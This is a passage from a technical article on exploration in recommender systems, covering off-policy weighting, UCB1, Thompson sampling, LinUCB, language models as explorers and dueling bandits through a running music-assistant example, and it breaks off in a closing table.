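Here xₜ is the context, aₜ the option the system chose, rₜ the reward and pₜ(aₜ) the recorded probability of that choice. The indicator 1{…} keeps only the rounds in which π would have made the same choice. If an option had a 5% chance of being chosen, each reward from it counts 20 times, to make up for the 19 similar rounds in which the system chose something else. On average, the weights exactly cancel the bias from the system choosing some options more often than others.

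A second listener's tastes depend on the day. The assistant favours A on weekdays and B at weekends, and uses ε = 0.1. An analyst wants to know what would happen if the assistant always played B.

| | Evenings | Chance of B | Evenings with B | Liked evenings with B | Liked ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 500 | 0.05 | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| Weekends | 200 | 0.95 | 190 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 700 | | 215 | 186 | 480 |

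The listener liked 186 of the 215 evenings with B, or 87%, but most of those evenings were on weekends. The weighted estimate is 480/700, or 69%. If the listener likes 76% of evenings under the current policy, always playing B would lower that share, even though B's raw average is higher.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Its standard error in this example is about 11 percentage points, mostly because there are only 25 weekday trials, so two years of one listener's records are not enough to reliably distinguish 69% from 76%. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that such methods have had relatively little impact in production, and their variance is a well-known difficulty. However, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) used them in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* to compare designs for Spotify's home page. They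 capped the weights to reduce the noise, which adds some bias.

Weighting cannot correct for an option that the system never shows. The method needs common support, which *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) defines as the old policy having a non-zero chance of making every choice that the new policy might make. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that without common support, the estimate is too low by exactly the reward that the missing choices would have earned. If the assistant had never played B on weekdays, the 300 in the table would be 0 and the estimate would fall to 26%. Like the self-confirming loop, the formula treats an untried option as one that nobody likes.

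### Correcting the data instead of exploring

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) propose a way to break the loop without random recommendations. They observe that past ratings influence new recommendations only through the preferences the system infers from them. An analyst who accounts for those inferred preferences can therefore estimate what people's ratings would have been if recommendations had not depended on past data.

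In the basic version, the system weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that it would recommend that item to that user, given the preferences it had inferred at the time. Ratings of surprising recommendations therefore count for more than ratings of obvious ones. The system then retrains on the weighted data and recommends as usual.

The method assumes overlap, meaning that at every step the system has some chance of recommending any set of items to any set of users. Real systems often violate this assumption, for instance by never recommending the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore extend the method to cases where each user-item pair has a non-zero chance of being recommended at some step, provided that tastes don't change. The system then fills in missing ratings for one step with ratings from other steps.

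The method thus avoids uniformly random recommendations, but it still needs variation in what people see. In one simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, each of a user's top 100 items was ten times as likely to be recommended as each of the other 900, so nearly half of the recommendations after the first round came from outside the top 100. The correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier method. It also improved accuracy in two other simulated environments, but a model trained on randomly sampled items was still more accurate in most cases.

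Causal adjustment makes better use of past exploration but cannot replace missing exploration. If the system never shows a user an item, it has no rating from that user to reweight. The trapped music assistant has data from one evening of B, but giving that evening more weight would only make the system more confident that the listener dislikes B.

### An early deployment at Spotify

In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues at Spotify (2018) combined random exploration and reweighting in Bart, a recommender for the service's home page. The page arranges items in rows called shelves, each with an explanation of why the user is seeing them. The team wanted to learn which items and which explanations suited each user. Trying every combination many times would have taken far too long, so Bart used a model that shared information between combinations through features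 such as region, age group, recent listening and time of day.

Bart filled each shelf one item at a time, drawing from a set of candidates, and ordered the shelves in the same way. It used the probabilities of these choices to reweight the training data. The team also used randomised records to predict the results of live experiments before running them.

McInerney and colleagues say reweighting may be enough when a model learns from data that a different model collected, but they advise designers to consider exploring as well when a model is trained repeatedly on data from its own recommendations. Netflix engineers have also listed unbiased training data as a benefit of uniform random exploration.

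### Where random exploration fails

Bart explored only among the candidates, not across Spotify's whole catalogue. In a catalogue of 10,000 songs, an epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 would pick any given song at random about once in 100,000 plays, and one play would provide little information about the song. Even trying each option once can take too many trials. Overman and Bayati found in simulations that with many options it was better to skip these initial trials and start from a prior estimate for each option, even a noisy one.

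Designers can also keep random exploration close to a user's past habits. Feijer and colleagues let their system choose the mix of music and podcasts at random 1.5% of the time. Drawing the mix from a range around the user's past habits produced more positive examples and a better model than drawing it uniformly, since uniform draws often strayed too far from what people wanted. But with a narrow range, the system is least likely to test the options its records are most misleading about.

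A single user provides only a small number of trials, which makes their preferences hard to estimate. McInerney and colleagues consider two items that people each click on 10% of the time. After ten showings of each, their observed click rates match in only 31.3% of cases. By the same arithmetic, such an item gets no clicks in its first ten showings about 35% of the time. When a taste is peculiar to one person, other users' reactions do little to make up for the lack of trials.

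Random choice is least suitable when some options are plainly bad. Slivkins notes that bandit methods were originally meant for designing medical trials that produce useful data while minimising harm to patients. With a constant ε, a fixed share of patients keeps receiving a treatment that earlier results have shown to be inferior. Rules guided by uncertainty can stop sooner, but they may still have to try a harmful option before avoiding it. An assistant that plans meals for someone with a nut allergy should not try a dish with nuts even once, so the designer has to exclude such dishes beforehand. Any evidence that an exclusion was unnecessary must then come from outside the system's own trials, for example from asking the person.

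## Exploring where the system is uncertain: optimism and Thompson sampling

Random exploration wastes many trials on options the system already has good evidence about. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, so trying it again would be pointless. The third has the same average as the second, but after only five trials it could still be the best. Epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally among the options, whereas optimism and Thompson sampling favour the third over the second.

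### Optimism

An optimistic rule scores each option by the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data, then picks the option with the highest score. Statisticians call this score an upper confidence bound, or UCB. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. It tries each option once and then uses the score

$$\text{score}_t(a) = \hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}}$$

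Here μ̂(a) is the option's average reward so far, n(a) is the number of times the system has tried it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks each time the system tries the option and grows slowly while the system tries other options.

Suppose the music assistant has played A on 20 evenings, 12 of which the listener liked, and B on one evening, which the listener disliked. A's score is 0.6 + √(2 ln 21/20), or about 1.15, and B's is 0 + √(2 ln 21), or about 2.47. The scores are too high to be liking rates, but only their order matters, so the assistant plays B. If the listener dislikes B again, its score falls to 1.76, which is still above A's. The listener would have to dislike B five times in a row, counting the first evening, before the assistant went back to A. For a listener who likes B on 80% of evenings, the chance of that is about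 1 in 3,000. Even then, B's bonus would grow while the assistant played A, and the assistant would soon try B again.

A short argument shows why UCB1 neglects an option only once it has tried it enough. The size of the bonus makes it very unlikely that an average differs from its true value by more than the bonus. Suppose that none does. The best option then scores at least its true average, μ*. An option whose true average is lower by Δ scores at most μ* − Δ plus twice its own bonus. UCB1 can therefore pick it only while twice the bonus is at least Δ, which means

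$$n(a) \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta^2}$$

An option far below the best reaches this limit after a few trials, while one close to the best needs many more. One bad evening is never enough to reach it, because the bonus after a single trial is so large.

In the two-genre problem, UCB1 keeps the scores of A and B roughly level, so it plays A about 130 times in the first thousand evenings and loses about 26 liked evenings. That is slightly more than the greedy rule's average loss of 24 and about twice that of epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. But under the greedy rule a minority of listeners each lose about 200, while UCB1 spreads its loss fairly evenly. UCB1 also explores less and less over time. By evening 10,000 it has lost about 62 liked evenings, compared with about 100 for epsilon-greedy.

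The logarithm in the bonus prevents permanent mistakes. If the bonus were 1/√n(a), the assistant would try B again after one bad evening. After a second, it would try B again only after many more evenings of A. After a third, B's score would be 0.58, while A's score can settle just above 0.6, so the assistant might never play B again. Just under 1% of listeners who like B on 80% of evenings would dislike it all three times. Banihashem and colleagues proved that fixed optimism has this weakness for bonuses of this form.

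### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed his method in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. Academics largely ignored it for decades, although several rediscovered it independently. The system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each option's average reward before there is any data. It updates this distribution with each new result, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

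The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for likes and dislikes. It has two parameters, α and β, and Beta(1, 1) treats every liking rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each like adds 1 to α and each dislike adds 1 to β, so the posterior mean, α/(α + β), moves towards the observed rate and the distribution narrows. In every round, the system draws one plausible liking rate from each option's posterior and picks the option with the highest draw.

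In the same state as before, the posterior is Beta(13, 9) for A and Beta(1, 2) for B. A draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds a given number x with probability (1 − x)². Averaging this over A's posterior gives the probability that the assistant plays B:

$$P(\text{play } B) = E\left[(1-\theta_A)^2\right] = \frac{9 \times 10}{22 \times 23} = \frac{90}{506} \approx 0.18$$

This is also the posterior probability that B is the better genre. Thompson sampling always chooses each option with the probability that the option is the best, given the prior and the data. In the example with 600, 400 and two successes, these probabilities are 0.82, almost 0, and 0.18.

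The table shows the chance that the assistant plays B next under each rule, given different results for B. A's record is fixed at 12 liked evenings out of 20.

| Evenings with B so far | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Thompson sampling | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 disliked | 0% | 5% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 disliked | 0% | 5% | 8% | 100% |
| 5 disliked | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 disliked, 1 liked | 0% | 5% | 37% | 100% |

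Epsilon-greedy gives B the same 5% chance in every row because B's average is always below A's. Thompson sampling adjusts B's chance after each result. A listener who really dislikes B soon hears it less often than under epsilon-greedy, while one evening when the listener likes B raises its chance from 18% to 37%. After the first dislike, B takes about six evenings on average to return under Thompson sampling, compared with 20 under epsilon-greedy.

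### Regret guarantees

The limit on n(a) implies a guarantee for UCB1. Each inferior option adds at most about 8 ln T/Δ, plus a small constant, to the expected regret after T rounds. Researchers had used Thompson sampling for years without such a guarantee before *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that its regret is logarithmic. With two options, the paper's bound is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Later work showed that for yes-or-no rewards, the regret of Thompson sampling grows as slowly as possible in the long run.

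These bounds become large when Δ is very small, even though confusing two nearly equal options does little harm. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a bound of order √(KT ln T) for K options that holds whatever the gaps are, and UCB1 has a guarantee of the same order. The epsilon-greedy schedule that needs no knowledge of the gaps has a weaker guarantee, of about T^(2/3).

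Such guarantees are weak for a single person. With a gap of 0.2, UCB1's bound allows a loss of about 276 liked evenings in the first thousand, more than the 200 that a trapped listener loses under the greedy rule, although UCB1's actual loss is closer to 26. Logarithmic growth becomes an advantage only over many rounds, which a service with millions of users reaches quickly but one listener may not.

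### Learning about one option from another

Both methods, as described so far, learn about each option separately. A music catalogue has far too many songs for that, so a practical system has to let one trial inform many estimates. LinUCB does this for optimism. It describes each combination of person and option by a list of features, x, and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, give the rule as

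$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\left(x_{t,a}^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_{t,a}^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_{t,a}}\right)$$

Here θ̂ₐ holds the estimated weights for option a. The matrix Aₐ starts as the identity matrix and gains a term xxᵀ each time the system tries the option, so it records which combinations of features were present and how often. The square root is large when the current features differ from those in earlier trials of the option. The constant α sets the degree of optimism.

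In the simplest version, each option has its own weights, so trying an option with one person informs the estimates of how similar people would respond to it. Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid version that adds weights shared by all options, so trying one option also informs the estimates for similar options.

Suppose that two features describe each song and that the same weights apply to every song. The first song has features (1, 0), the second (0.8, 0.6) and the third (0, 1), and all three start with a bonus of α. After ten plays of the first song, its bonus falls to 0.30α. The second song's bonus falls to 0.65α because the two songs are partly similar, while the third keeps its full bonus. However often the system plays the first song, the second song's bonus never falls below 0.6α, because those plays give no information about the second feature.

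Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the main news panel of Yahoo's front page. For part of the site's traffic in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the featured article at random from a pool chosen by editors. The researchers replayed these records to each method. When the method chose the article that Yahoo had shown, they kept the event and revealed whether the visitor had clicked; otherwise they skipped it. Because Yahoo's choices were random, the click rate in the kept events is an unbiased estimate of what the method would have achieved with similar visitors. They tuned each method on one day's 4.7 million events and evaluated it on about 36 million from a later week.

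The methods explored on one share of the traffic, and the site served the rest greedily, using what they had learned. The table gives click rates on the greedy traffic as multiples of the rate under random choice. In the last column, the methods learned from only 1% of the data.

| Method | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| UCB, no features | 1.59 | 1.35 |
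| Epsilon-greedy, separate weights | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| Epsilon-greedy, hybrid | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.73 | 1.48 |

The study is best known for finding that LinUCB increased clicks by 12.5% over epsilon-greedy without features. Most of that gain came from the features, since epsilon-greedy with the same features gained 10.8%. Optimism contributed much more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, hybrid LinUCB gained 20.1% and hybrid epsilon-greedy 8.8%. Optimism also lost fewer clicks during exploration. With all the data but no features, the click rate during exploration was 1.57 for UCB and 1.33 for epsilon-greedy.

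The features were only a constant and each visitor's similarity to five typical groups of users, so they could not capture a preference unique to one visitor.

A more recent method, from *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026), explores shared features before individual items. The idea came from an experiment in which people had to infer a customer's tastes in food and often tested one attribute thoroughly before moving on to another. The algorithm first picks broad groups of tags, such as genre or mood, then specific tags, and then an item that has them. It uses the result to update its estimates at all three levels.

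On records from MovieLens, Last.fm and Amazon, this reduced regret over 10,000 rounds by 4.5% to 31% when neural networks estimated the rewards. With LinUCB, it helped only on MovieLens. For new MovieLens users, regret on the tenth recommendation fell from 0.239 to 0.060 with one of the neural methods. But the test could offer people only items on which their feedback was already recorded, so it shows faster learning about things they had already encountered and can't show whether the method would discover that they like something they had never tried.

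### When the system is wrongly confident

Sharing information speeds up learning only if the system is right about which things are similar. Suppose its features make B look identical to a third genre, C, which the listener likes on 20% of evenings. After 100 evenings of C, LinUCB's estimate for B is about 0.2, although the assistant has never played it. With α = 2.36, the value Li and colleagues' formula gives for 95% confidence, B's score is about 0.43. A's estimate alone is 0.6, so the assistant keeps playing A and never tries B. Unlike the original trap, this one comes from a wrong model of the listener's tastes, which treats evidence about C as evidence about B.

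Li and colleagues met a related problem when they gave some methods a "warm start", in which a model trained on data from September 2008 adjusted the estimates for each user. The warm start improved click rates overall, but it did not help UCB find the best articles for the greedy part of the traffic. UCB explores according to its confidence intervals, which did not account for possible bias in the old model, so it had difficulty correcting that bias.

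The prior can cause the same problem in Thompson sampling. Suppose the assistant already knows A's rate is 60% and starts with a prior of Beta(1, 10) for B, perhaps because similar listeners disliked it. This is equivalent to a uniform prior followed by nine dislikes. The chance of playing B is then 0.4¹⁰ per evening, or about once in 26 years. The rule still explores, since that chance is above zero, but too rarely to break the loop for this listener in practice. Slivkins notes that guarantees for Bayesian problems typically hold on average over the prior. They therefore give little protection to a person whom the prior treats as very unlikely.

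A good prior still helps. Russo and colleagues describe a designer who uses click rates from past advertisements to choose a prior of Beta(1, 100), which almost rules out rates above 5%. When they simulated three options with rates drawn from similar distributions, a uniform prior led to higher regret and slower learning than the correct priors. In preference learning, it is safer to choose a prior that is too vague than one that is too confident, because a vague prior is corrected by the unnecessary trials it causes, while a confident one prevents the trials that would reveal its error.

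Computing the posterior exactly is usually impossible for neural networks, and an approximation can be overconfident too. Ensemble sampling trains several models on randomly altered versions of the data and picks one at random each round. If all of them underrate an option, the system never tries it. Russo and colleagues report that small ensembles are greedier and tend to settle on an option too early, though 30 models were enough in a simulation with 100 options.

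Even an accurate posterior becomes overconfident if the person's tastes change. If a listener dislikes B on its first ten evenings, Thompson sampling will play it again only about once in 24,000 evenings, so it will almost certainly miss a later change of taste. Epsilon-greedy would still play it once in 20. Russo and colleagues describe a version that moves each posterior slightly back towards the prior in every round, so that old evidence gradually loses weight. If the posterior moves 1% of the way each evening, the chance of playing B is back to about 12% after 200 evenings without a trial. But this system never stops exploring, even when tastes are stable.

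### Certain and random choices

Apart from ties, UCB1 always makes the same choice in the same state, whereas Thompson sampling's choice can vary. This matters when feedback arrives late. Suppose the assistant has to plan a week of music, starting from 12 liked evenings of A and one disliked evening of B. UCB1 would schedule B for all seven evenings, because the scores cannot change until the listener reacts. Thompson sampling would schedule B about once on average, with a 75% chance of including it at least once. Agrawal and Goyal list low regret under delayed feedback as one of Thompson sampling's attractions. Designers can also adapt UCB1 to delayed feedback, for instance by counting planned trials when computing the bonus.

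Thompson sampling's random choices also suit inverse-probability weighting, as long as the posterior gives each option some chance of being best. The system has to compute or simulate the probability of each choice, since the draws don't provide it directly. These probabilities can also be so small that the weighted estimates become useless. A deterministic rule such as UCB1 also explores, but it doesn't provide the probabilities that the weighting needs.

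UCB1 and Thompson sampling also differ in how they handle large catalogues. UCB1 gives an untried option an unlimited bonus, so it tries every option once before using its scores to choose. With 10,000 songs, a listener who played 20 a day would spend more than 16 months on this first pass. Thompson sampling can start from a prior under which most songs are unlikely to be favourites, so it may never play many of them.

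Recommending several items at once makes the excess optimism worse. Russo and colleagues simulated a site where each visitor sees a list of items and clicks the first attractive one, if any. They measured regret as the expected number of clicks lost over 20,000 visits.

| Method | 1,000 items, lists of 100 | 50 items, lists of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 | 183 |
| Greedy | 135 | 334 |
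| UCB1 | 1,223 | 711 |
| UCB1 with the best bonus size | 115 | 160 |

UCB1 does so badly because it scores a list as though every item had its highest plausible appeal, which is very unlikely to be true of all 100 at once. Shrinking the bonus to a twentieth of its normal size made UCB1 slightly better than greedy on the larger problem. On the smaller problem, shrinking it to a tenth made UCB1 better than Thompson sampling. But the researchers found these sizes by trying many values on the same simulated problems, which a designer usually cannot do with real people.

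The comparison also favoured Thompson sampling because its prior matched the distribution that generated the items. When both methods used a uniform prior on the larger problem, Thompson sampling's regret rose only from 72 to 82, while greedy's fell from 135 to 102. Russo and colleagues suggest that the uniform prior may have helped greedy by making untried items look far more attractive than they were. Starting with high estimates is a simple form of optimism.

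Thompson sampling also does not account for how long a person will use the service. If they will use it only a few times, a rule that stops searching once it finds a good option can do better than one that keeps looking for the best.

### Language models as explorers

An AI assistant built on a language model often has no separate bandit algorithm. It reads a record of earlier choices and reactions, then decides what to offer next. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models explore when the prompt simply describes the problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompts varied in whether they included, among other things, a hint about exploration, a summary of past results or a request to reason step by step.

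With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 often behaved like the greedy rule. In more than 60% of the 20 runs of 500 rounds, it chose the best button only a few times and then abandoned it. Average rewards would not have revealed the problem early on. In ten shorter runs of 100 rounds, the median reward was higher than under Thompson sampling, because GPT-4 found the best button quickly by luck in some of them. Yet in half of these runs, it never pressed the best button during the last 50 rounds. The same happened in 1% of runs with Thompson sampling, 2% with UCB and 48% with the greedy rule.

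Two prompts that asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button led to the opposite failure: it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never focused on the better ones. The only set-up that worked combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each button's average and number of trials, and a strong request for step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, this set-up neglected the best button for the whole second half in only 3% of cases. Without the table, the figure was 12%. Such a table may be hard to draw up when describing a person's tastes to an assistant, because most real choices differ from one another in many ways.

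These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The way of measuring failure is still useful. A tester should check how often an assistant stops trying the best option altogether, since good average results can hide this.

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) instead use language models to carry out the steps of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several stages. One model keeps a written account of what the system has learned and how uncertain it is. A second reads the account and proposes one plausible description of the world. A third acts as though that description were true, and the first then revises the account based on the results. For the music assistant, the account might record that the listener likes A on about 60% of evenings and that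 one bad evening is the only evidence about B.

On the same five-option problem, this system had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when the researchers raised the second model's sampling temperature, which controls how varied its output is, to 1.2. At temperatures of 1 or below, the proposed description often favoured whichever option had succeeded most so far, and the system became nearly greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret to grow in proportion to time over longer runs at these lower settings. The system can therefore explore too little even when its written description of uncertainty is correct, because the samples drawn from that description vary too little.

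The method also worked on tasks that have no convenient Beta distribution. In the word-guessing game Wordle, a system using GPT-4o in all three roles explored more effectively than three other designs for language-model agents. Even with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the best of those designs was not significantly better than the GPT-4o system. None of the prompts included an instruction to explore, so the exploration came from the sampling procedure.

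In another test, the system had 20 turns to ask a customer questions and suggest solutions to a technical problem. GPT-4o first listed possible causes with a probability for each. Sometimes the list omitted the true cause, and the method then lost its clear advantage over the other designs. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without identifying it as the answer, the method did far better than the rest. An assistant that learns tastes this way has the same weakness. If its written account leaves out a possible preference, the assistant never samples that preference and so never acts on it.

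### Thompson sampling at LinkedIn

Large services more often combine Thompson sampling with an ordinary neural network. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes DragonBandit, which LinkedIn uses to choose which marketing messages to show its members. The network predicts how much seeing a message raises someone's chance of buying a product, so that LinkedIn doesn't spend money on people who would have bought it anyway.

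Like the related neural linear bandit, DragonBandit treats only the network's last layer as uncertain. It approximates the posterior over that layer with a normal distribution, which is wider where past data cover the current features poorly, much as in LinUCB. For each decision, it draws plausible effects from this distribution and passes them to a program that assigns messages within budget and frequency limits. The method takes little extra work because LinkedIn can add it to a network that has already been trained. But it treats the earlier layers as certain, so errors in how they represent people or products can go unexplored.

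Wei and colleagues ran a simulation with public data from a shopping site to study the effect of exploration separately. They removed most of the training records for some options so that the estimated effects of those options were unreliable and could have the wrong sign. The exploring system did worse than the greedy versions at first, overtook them after about 50 updates and stayed ahead for the rest of the 200 rounds. Its advantage was larger when the initial data were more distorted.

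LinkedIn then randomly assigned members to the full system or its existing one for eight weeks. The new system raised the company's main measure of long-term value by 7.20% (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%). The new system changed the predictions, the allocation method and the exploration together, and it could also withhold messages, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from Thompson sampling. The experiment also measured value to the company, which may differ from how much members liked what they saw.

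## Exploring by asking people to choose between options

Most of the methods so far give a person one option at a time and record the reaction. A system can instead offer two or more options and record which one the person chooses. To get this comparison feedback, the music assistant might play a minute each of A and B, then ask which the listener wants for the evening. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, note that people find it hard to put precise numbers on how much they value things, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead of ratings.

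### What a choice reveals

The usual model of such choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a score, r, and assumes that a person chooses option a over option b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. The listener chooses B over A 73% of the time if B scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if B scores two points higher. The assistant infers scores from choices. If the listener picks B in seven of ten comparisons, the best estimate of B's lead is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

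The scores also predict choices that the assistant has never observed. If B leads A by one point and a third genre, C, leads B by one point, the listener should choose C over A 88% of the time. This works only if the listener's choices are consistent, because no set of scores fits someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every genre's score leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the listener loves both genres or just dislikes one less. If this distinction matters, the assistant can add "neither" to the choices.

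Comparison feedback doesn't break a self-confirming loop by itself. If the assistant only asks people to compare A with similar genres, it still learns nothing about B. Deciding which options to compare is also an exploration problem.

### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, the system picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. It usually looks for the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. When preferences form a cycle, there may be no such option, so the system looks instead for a Copeland winner, which beats the largest number of others. Ten options make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so testing every pair thoroughly is impractical.

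Wu and Liu adapted Thompson sampling to this problem in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016). Their method draws from the posterior twice in each round, once for each option:

1. For every pair, turn the record of wins and losses into a Beta posterior for the chance that one option beats the other.
2. Set aside any option that is very unlikely to be the winner, according to confidence bounds.
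3. Draw a plausible chance for every pair, and pick the remaining option that beats the most others in this draw.
4. Draw again for the pairs that include this first option, and pick the opponent with the highest drawn chance of beating it. Skip opponents that clearly beat it already. The first option counts as its own opponent, with a chance of one half.
5. Offer the two options, record the winner and update the posterior.

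If the listener has compared A and B four times and chosen B once, a uniform prior gives a Beta(2, 4) posterior for the probability that the listener chooses B over A. That leaves a 19% chance that the listener prefers B. Each evening, the assistant draws twice from this posterior to pick a genre. The draws differ on about 30% of evenings, and the assistant offers both genres. On 66% both draws favor A and it plays A, and on 4% both favor B and it plays B. As evidence builds up for either genre, the assistant offers the choice less often.

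*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, reports that the expected regret after T rounds is at most of order K² log T for K options, provided that no two options are exactly evenly matched. If there is a Condorcet winner, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T. In the long run, regret then depends mainly on the number of options rather than the much larger number of pairs.

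### The familiar option stays available

If the assistant tests B by playing it, a listener who would have preferred A spends the evening listening to B. Offering both avoids this because the listener can still choose A. Some researchers therefore measure weak regret, which is how far the better of the two offered options falls short of the best option overall. It is zero whenever the best option is one of the two.

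Offering a choice can even please the listener more often than always playing the better genre. If the listener can tell which genre they would enjoy tonight, and their moods for the two vary independently, they miss out only when they would like neither. This happens on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of evenings, so they enjoy the other 92%, compared with 80% if the assistant always plays B. The remaining drawbacks are that choosing takes time and B takes up space on the screen.

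However, the same freedom can keep a preference hidden. A listener who expects to dislike B may choose A every time and never hear B, while the assistant counts each choice as evidence against B. After ten such choices, the posterior probability that the listener prefers B is about 1 in 2,000. The listener's false belief now helps sustain the loop, along with the assistant's. Playing a minute of each genre before asking makes this less likely, because the listener can then judge B from some recent experience.

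### The best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about

A set of options can serve as a recommendation, from which the person picks what they like, or as a question, whose answer improves the next recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under certain assumptions these two purposes don't conflict, even though exploitation and exploration usually do.

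They compare two values of a set S. Write P(x) for the probability that the person chooses x from the set, and EU(y | x) for the expected value of option y once the system has seen that choice. Then

$$\text{value as a recommendation} = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\, EU(x \mid x)$$

$$\text{value as a question} = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\, \max_{y} EU(y \mid x)$$

In the first case, the person gets the option they chose. In the second, they get whichever option now looks best, even if it wasn't in the set.

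Suppose an assistant is unsure which of two kinds of listener it serves. There is a 70% chance that the listener enjoys A on 70% of evenings, the similar genre C on 60% and B on 20%, and a 30% chance that they enjoy A on 60%, C on 50% and B on 80%. A has the highest expected value (0.67), followed by C (0.57) and B (0.38).

| Pair offered | First kind chooses | Second kind chooses | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
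|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B and C | C | B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| A and B | A | B | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A system that offers the two options with the highest expected value will offer A and C. Both kinds of listener choose A, so the system learns nothing and including C doesn't help. Offering B and C reveals which kind of listener the system has, but the first kind has nothing better than C to choose. Offering A and B is best for both learning about the listener and satisfying them, even though B has the lowest expected value.

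The proof relies on an operation that replaces every option in a set with the best recommendation the system could make after the person chose that option. Applied to B and C, it replaces C with A and keeps B. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the new set's value as a recommendation is at least as high as the old set's value as a question. So the best set to recommend is worth at least as much as the best question. Since a set is never worth less as a question than as a recommendation, the best set to recommend is also a best question.

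Repeating the operation until the set stops changing is also a fast way to find good sets. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), Viappiani and Boutilier report that this took 0.05 seconds for a catalogue of 506 products, while an exact search for the best recommendation set took two days and a direct search for the best question took two weeks. The repeated operation can stop at a set that is not the best, but in most of their simulations the system found the ideal product after a few questions.

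The theorem assumes that a set is worth as much as its best item, so unwanted items don't lower its value. It also assumes that the person always picks their true favourite. If they instead pick each of the other items with a small fixed probability, the result still holds for sets of up to a given size. If their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best set to recommend is close to the best question.

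A more important restriction for hidden preferences is that the theorem only covers planning one question ahead. If the assistant gave the second kind of listener a probability of 1%, A and B would still be the best pair, because C adds nothing for anyone. But suppose one listener in five likes C more than A, by five percentage points. Adding C to the list then gains one liked evening per 100, while adding B gains only 0.2. The best set includes C, and the rare listener who loves B gets no chance to show it. A system that planned for many evenings might still offer B, because a listener who chose it once could then enjoy it for years.

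Within the same one-step view, *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* shows that no question with k possible answers is more useful than the best question of the form "which of these k options is best?" A yes-or-no question about, say, tempo or instruments is therefore no more useful than the best comparison between two options, as long as the person can answer the comparison accurately.

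### Unshown options

A system that records only what people chose can easily treat an option it never showed as one they turned down. Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, designed a model that avoids this mistake. It gives each option k a preference θₖ, with all the preferences summing to 1, and assumes that a person offered the set C chooses k with probability

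$$P(k \mid C) = \frac{\theta_k}{\sum_{j \in C} \theta_j}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The sum in the denominator covers only the options offered, so a choice gives no information about options outside that set.

In one of their examples there are three options, but the person only ever sees the first two, and chooses the first ten times and the second five times. With a uniform prior, the estimates work out as follows:

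| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 (never shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choices | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Model that ignores what was on offer | 61% | 33% | 6% |
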